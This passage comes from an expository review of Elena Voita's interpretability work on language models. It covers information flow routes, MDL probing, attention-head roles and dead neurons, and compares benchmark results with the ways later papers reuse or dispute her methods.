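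Their broader point about templates is right, and researchers who use patching accept it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the contrasting input "defines the task to a large extent". They therefore fix the contrasting prompts in advance for everyone, which makes the results comparable, though someone still has to choose the contrast.

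### What the routes showed in Llama 2

The method needs no contrasting prompts, so Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences from the web to find which heads were important in general.

Previous-token heads were by far the most important heads in almost every layer where they occurred. Voita's 2019 study had found similar heads in translation encoders, but had defined them by their attention weights. The role also holds up under the new definition, which is based on contributions and requires more than half of a head's influence to come from the previous token in at least 70% of cases.

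Other important heads, mostly in the lower layers, merge subwords. When a word is split into several tokens, these heads bring information from its earlier tokens to its later ones. They contribute almost nothing at the first token of a word.

Ferrando and Voita then compared general text with code, arithmetic and text in Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on general text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but each had a few of its own. The three foreign languages shared heads for non-English text and had none of their own. As a further check, the researchers analysed the weights of some specialised heads and found that one active on code promotes tokens such as "iOS" and "Xcode". These tokens fit well with the head's activity on code, but the researchers didn't remove the head to see whether the model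 became worse at code.

They also happened to find that most layers left the residual stream almost unchanged at the first full stop in a text. For later tokens, that position acted much like the marker at the start of the text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". A researcher who studied only prepared templates could easily have missed this pattern.

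In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) turned the method into an interactive program. A user selects a prediction, sees its route as a graph, and clicks on a head or neuron to see which tokens it promotes or suppresses. The developers tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters. One use they suggest is checking whether a model produces desired and undesired behaviour by different routes, "e.g., in safety settings", but they report no such experiment.

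### Does a high score mean a part matters?

A vector can make up most of a sum and still have little effect on the prediction if later layers don't use it. Attribution alone can't rule this out. Hanna and colleagues tested their circuit by giving GPT-2 the "01" input everywhere outside it, and the model kept 89.5% of its performance. When they gave the "01" input to the circuit instead, the model could no longer do the task. Ferrando and Voita reported no comparable test of their routes, but other researchers have since run some.

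The most informative is the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which includes information flow routes and classifies them as a non-causal method. For each method, they build circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. They replace everything outside the circuit with values from a contrasting prompt and calculate

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

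where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for the contrasting prompt, and "empty" means that they have replaced every component. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit behaves like the full model. The final score is the average distance from 1 across all sizes, so lower is better.

The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The table compares it with information flow routes and random circuits.

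| Task | Model | Random | Information flow routes | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice (colours) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
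| Multiple choice (colours) | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Multiple choice (colours) | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Science questions, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Science questions, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, hard | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Information flow routes did better than random circuits in eight of the eleven cases, though sometimes only slightly, and worse than attribution patching in all of them. Their best results on the indirect object task were on GPT-2 small, the model Ferrando and Voita had used for that task. On Llama-3.1, the routes did worse than chance.

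The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method. Mueller and colleagues adapted it to score direct connections between components, whereas the original follows the residual stream block by block. Circuits also score better on their test when they capture what differs between two prompts, while the routes include everything that contributed to one prediction. Parts that function the same way on both prompts therefore take up room in the circuit without improving its score. Ferrando and Voita had removed such parts by comparing routes, but the benchmark left out this step.

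Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check each method's answer directly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, information flow routes scored 0.71, the same as the best method overall, and random circuits scored 0.44. Information flow routes can therefore find the right connections in at least one simple case.

The benchmark also weakens Ferrando and Voita's argument that their method is faster. Patching every connection is slow, but attribution patching needs only a few runs however many connections there are, and it was often more accurate. On the indirect object task with Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49 and attribution patching 0.02 (lower is better), although Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for exact patching. Ferrando and Voita's remaining argument is that their method needs no contrasting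 prompt. Attribution patching can use average values instead of a contrasting prompt, but it then usually scored worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

Information flow routes did better under a different intervention. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1 8B by several methods, then removed or restored the top-ranked ones. On two tasks, removing the parts that information flow routes ranked highest reduced the model's confidence score to 0.32 and 0.02, compared with 19.77 and 21.85 for random parts. Restoring them gave 34.72 and 29.15, compared with 27.55 and 27.54 for random parts. The paper's own method did best, but the routes clearly identify parts that the model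 needs. Their smaller advantage in the restoring test suggests that many of these parts are necessary for almost any prediction and don't produce the particular answer by themselves.

This is partly because the algorithm starts from the final vector, not from the score of a particular word. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) examined how much credit several methods give to each name in a sentence. In prompts with three different names, information flow routes gave a name no more credit for predicting itself than for predicting one of the others. The paper notes that this comparison has no ground truth, but a method that gives the same credit in both cases can't explain why the model chose "Mary" over "John", which activation patching can test.

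## How other researchers use her work

Researchers may cite earlier work as background, or because they are reusing a method, retesting a result or disputing it. Reuse shows that the work changed what other people did, while retests and disputes help to show whether it was right. A citation count adds all of these together, so even a very high count wouldn't show whether the work influenced other researchers or was right.

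Of ten papers that cite Voita, eight of them from 2025 or 2026, six reuse one of her methods or definitions, three mention her work as background, and one both retests and disputes one of her results. The sample is too small to estimate rates, and it probably exaggerates reuse, because most of the papers came from searching preprints for the names of her studies, which tends to miss papers that cite a study only in passing. It also leaves out the early critics of MDL and the benchmark tests of information flow routes, which would add to the disputes and retests.

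Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *From Insights to Actions* that other researchers cite influential interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for their methods and least often to compare results. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers from everything published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, and the papers that these cite or that cite them. Voita's head study appeared at ACL in 2019 and her MDL study at EMNLP in 2020, so the pattern may well apply to them, but Mosbach and colleagues give no figures for individual researchers.

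### Attention heads in research and teaching

Researchers now cite the 2019 head study mainly for the general facts that heads specialise and that many can be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* cites it for the second. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes Voita's gates as a refinement of ablation, in which researchers switch off heads and measure the damage. It also says the gates identify "which heads are essential". The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim because the encoder could reorganise as it lost heads, a qualification that is easily left out of a short background mention.

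Several 2026 papers on related problems in language models list the study in their references. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* prunes heads that direct most of their attention to the first token. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* masks heads one after another and sorts them into groups for English, Hindi, both languages and miscellaneous. A reference-list entry alone doesn't show what a paper took from the study, so neither is among the ten.

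Researchers now also use head roles to save memory. Voita removed whole heads, while *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) keeps every head but limits which tokens most of them can read. A language model stores information about all earlier tokens for its heads to use, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. The method keeps the full store only for retrieval heads, the few that look up relevant content far back in the text. The other heads mostly use nearby tokens, so the method discards the information stored for them about distant tokens.

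*Head Pursuit* (2025) adds a causal test. It scores attention heads for a property such as colours, sentiments or numbers, then reverses or strengthens the output of the relevant heads. Reversing the output made the model worse at the related task, and strengthening it made the property more common in what the model produced. Ferrando and Voita ran no such test on the heads they linked to code. Many groups have studied specialised heads, so the resemblance between these papers and Voita's work is not evidence that their ideas came from her.

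Her results are also used in teaching. *Transformer (part 2)*, a set of 2025 lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, describes positional and syntactic heads, then uses her pruning results to answer the question "Do we need all the rest?" The slides note that the surviving heads took over functions from those removed, but that roles are "a bit less crisp" in large language models. Later slides cite Voita and Titov on whether a probe has learned the task by itself, then raise the separate question of whether the model uses what the probe finds. Voita took her doctorate at Edinburgh, so the slides are weak evidence of how far her work has spread.

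### Description length as a working tool

MDL probing has the clearest record of reuse, with four of the six cases. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because the results of ordinary probes depend heavily on their settings. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which looks for features of speech sounds in models of word formation, gives another of Voita and Titov's reasons, which is that an ordinary probe can do well even on random labels or random vectors.

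The speech-sound study needed to compare languages whose datasets differ in size, so it reports a ratio:

compression = uniform code / online code

A higher ratio means the labels are easier to extract. In the invented example with 1,000 labels, representation A would score 2,000 / 770 = 2.6, and representation B would score 2,000 / 1,090 = 1.8. The ratio makes datasets easier to compare, but it still depends on their size, a dependence that Whitney and colleagues criticised.

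The third case is *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which uses an MDL probe to help assess methods that highlight the parts of a text a model relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the probe in almost the same words, so although a citation index would count two papers, they reflect a single decision to use the method.

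*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a thesis, changes the method more substantially by extending the online code from single labels to whole sentences. In the first block, each sentence costs

length × log₂ V bits

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A 20-token sentence would cost 300 bits with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, since each token takes 15 bits. A translation model trained on the earlier blocks then encodes the later ones. The thesis measures how many bits each language takes by itself and how many it takes given the other, on six translation datasets. It therefore uses the code to study data, with no representation to probe.

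### A challenge to MDL probing

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) investigated why probes often score nearly as well on a random network as on a trained one, the problem that had motivated MDL probing. They suspected that the test data was responsible. In many of the 17 datasets they examined, a large share of the test items also appeared in the training data with only one label, so a probe could memorise the answers even if the vectors contained no useful information. They removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, with copies that had random weights.

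The table gives the accuracy of two probes on BERT for one part-of-speech dataset. The figures for the full test set are calculated from the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Probe | Test items | Trained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 97% | 62% |
| Linear | Memorisable items removed | 82% | 17% |
| One hidden layer | All | 97% | 80% |
| One hidden layer | Memorisable items removed | 83% | 28% |

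The random model lost more accuracy than the trained one in 11 of the 17 datasets. This is good evidence that memorisation had been hiding real differences between the models, and that a simple probe can often reveal them. But simple probes didn't always distinguish the models. A linear probe that predicted whether two words in a standard collection of parsed sentences were grammatically linked scored 64% with trained BERT and 63% with random BERT.

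The comparison also differs from Voita and Titov's because their random ELMo kept its trained word embeddings, while these copies of BERT were random throughout. As the table shows, accuracy already separated trained from random BERT before any filtering, so Ray Choudhury and Kalra started from an easier case.

They also argued from theory that MDL may add little on large datasets. For a simple probe with p parameters and n examples, the cost of describing the probe is roughly

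(p / 2) log n

This part of the code length is the same for trained and random vectors if the probe and the number of examples are the same, so any difference in code length depends only on how well the probe fits the labels. The argument is sound for a probe of fixed size. But with Voita and Titov's variational code, the probes were much smaller for real tags than for random ones, so this part did depend on the task.

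Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism of MDL probes. Removing memorisable items works well when memorisation is the main problem. But they offer no automatic way to clean a new dataset, so a researcher has to find its biases first.

### Dead neurons in other models

The 2023 neuron study gave researchers categories to look for in other models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) applies them to Mamba, a family of language models that don't use attention. It cites Voita and colleagues for its definition of "dead", but counts subspaces of the model's internal vectors instead of single neurons. Dead subspaces are most common in the early layers, as dead neurons are in OPT. Token detectors also peak early, although the larger Mamba models gain more of them in the middle layers. A subspace counts as a token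 detector if it is consistently very active for some token, which is a looser test than the 95% thresholds for OPT. The similar pattern is encouraging, but the paper reuses the categories without strictly retesting the OPT findings.

*Aurora* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, gives better evidence about dead neurons. It reports that in the openly available model Rnj-1, many neurons in the early layers are dead, but fewer than 0.1% are dead in each layer after the tenth. Over 99% of these dead neurons were dead on every dataset, whether it contained code, mathematics or ordinary text. Most of them therefore don't seem to be neurons that activate only on another subject, a possibility that Voita and her co-authors had left open for OPT.

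*Aurora* also raises a different explanation, that the share of dead neurons depends strongly on model size and on how large the random starting weights are. This is compatible with Voita and colleagues' suggestion that early layers have too few patterns to occupy all their neurons. But if the starting weights matter a great deal, dead neurons are partly an accident of training and are weaker evidence of how a model divides up its work.

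### Information flow routes, and Ferrando's next project

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) reuse information flow routes most fully in *Time Course MechInterp*, which studies how OLMo-7B, an open language model, learns to recall facts. They took 40 snapshots from the first 200,000 training steps, plus the finished model, and traced routes for 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada. They thought other circuit-finding methods would need too much computation for so many snapshots. They also repeat Ferrando and Voita's arguments about prompt design and self-repair.

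Hakimi and colleagues sorted the heads by where they appeared in the routes. A general head appeared for more than 10% of the tokens in a sentence, averaged over all the facts. An answer-specific head appeared when the model predicted the answer to a particular fact, and didn't qualify for any broader role. Between the first snapshot and the finished model, general heads increased from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. Of the 1,024 heads, 423 had a role in the finished model, up from 113. The model seems to rely on general heads early and add specialised ones later.

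Their claim that answer-specific heads keep changing roles is less well supported. The overlap between these heads in the last snapshot and in the finished model was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. But the last snapshot was from step 200,000 and the finished model from step 651,581, so the heads had more than 450,000 steps to change. The routes are also least reliable for this role, since they can include heads that do nothing to favour "Ottawa" over another city.

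Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, mention information flow routes only as background. Their method trains a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same internal vector, so that a researcher can see what those inputs have in common. They suggest first using patching or attribution to find the active components, then using their method to work out what those components do. Voita followed the same order in 2019, although Huang and colleagues don't credit her with it.

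Ferrando then co-wrote a broad survey of the field, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Its main diagram of the Transformer is based on figures from both of his papers with Voita. The survey divides methods into those that locate the parts of a model responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information in its vectors. This division is close to Voita's interest in which parts matter and what they do, though it is also a natural way to organise the subject.

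The primer still presents distance-based scores like ALTI's as one way to measure a token's contribution, and explains that attention weights ignore the size of the vectors they multiply. It also cites Voita's 2021 work among the applications of layer-wise relevance propagation. But it also covers gradients, perturbations and causal interventions, and argues for one approach much less than the paper on information flow routes did. In the introduction, Ferrando and his co-authors, not Voita, give safety and fairness as reasons to understand capable models.

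### NLP analysis and mechanistic interpretability

Many researchers now call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. Hakimi and colleagues describe its aim as reverse-engineering neural networks into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. The name is associated with researchers who often publish on company blogs and online forums, but Voita published mainly at NLP conferences.

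The boundary between NLP analysis and mechanistic interpretability has become hard to draw. Hakimi and colleagues place information flow routes within mechanistic interpretability. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* credits mechanistic interpretability with showing that heads specialise in linguistic relations, but the two studies it cites for this are NLP analyses from 2019. *HydraHead* (2026), which combines different types of attention according to what each head does, lists Voita's head study alongside *On the biology of a large language model*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Ideas have also moved from mechanistic interpretability into NLP analysis. The primer takes its residual-stream view of the Transformer from a 2021 online article by Anthropic researchers.

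Similar ideas can also develop separately. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually prefer autoencoders that use as few features as possible, but this favours enormous dictionaries with a separate entry for every special case. If L features are active out of D, and each active value takes B bits, the message takes at most about

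L × (B + log₂ D) bits

A larger dictionary takes more bits to specify which features are active. For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000, the description takes about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the original vector. This somewhat overstates the saving, because the autoencoder reconstructs the vector imperfectly. On images of handwritten digits, the autoencoder with the shortest description learned features that looked like pen strokes, while sparser ones learned features that looked like whole digits.

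This resembles Voita and Titov's approach, but Ayonrinde and colleagues don't cite them. They draw on the general theory of description length, which Voita and Titov also used. They also pay little attention to the decoder's description length, since it becomes negligible with enough data, whereas the probe's description length was central to Voita and Titov's argument. Ayonrinde and colleagues' work looks like a parallel development rather than a result of her influence.

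Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Of those who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and can't do. Of the 29 papers that respondents named more than once as influences, 24% involved probing and 21% attention analysis, both of which Voita has worked on, and 17% involved mechanistic interpretability.

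The citation data suggest a more modest influence on the most prominent NLP research. Of the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to automatic labels from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. Respondents complained that interpretability research often lacks practical uses, and 10% of those who said what was missing mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods. Voita's hallucination detector is the kind of practical result they wanted, while the disputes over MDL and information flow routes are examples of that disagreement. The citation graph can't show how much her work has influenced mechanistic interpretability, because it starts from two NLP conferences and may miss influential work on forums and blogs.
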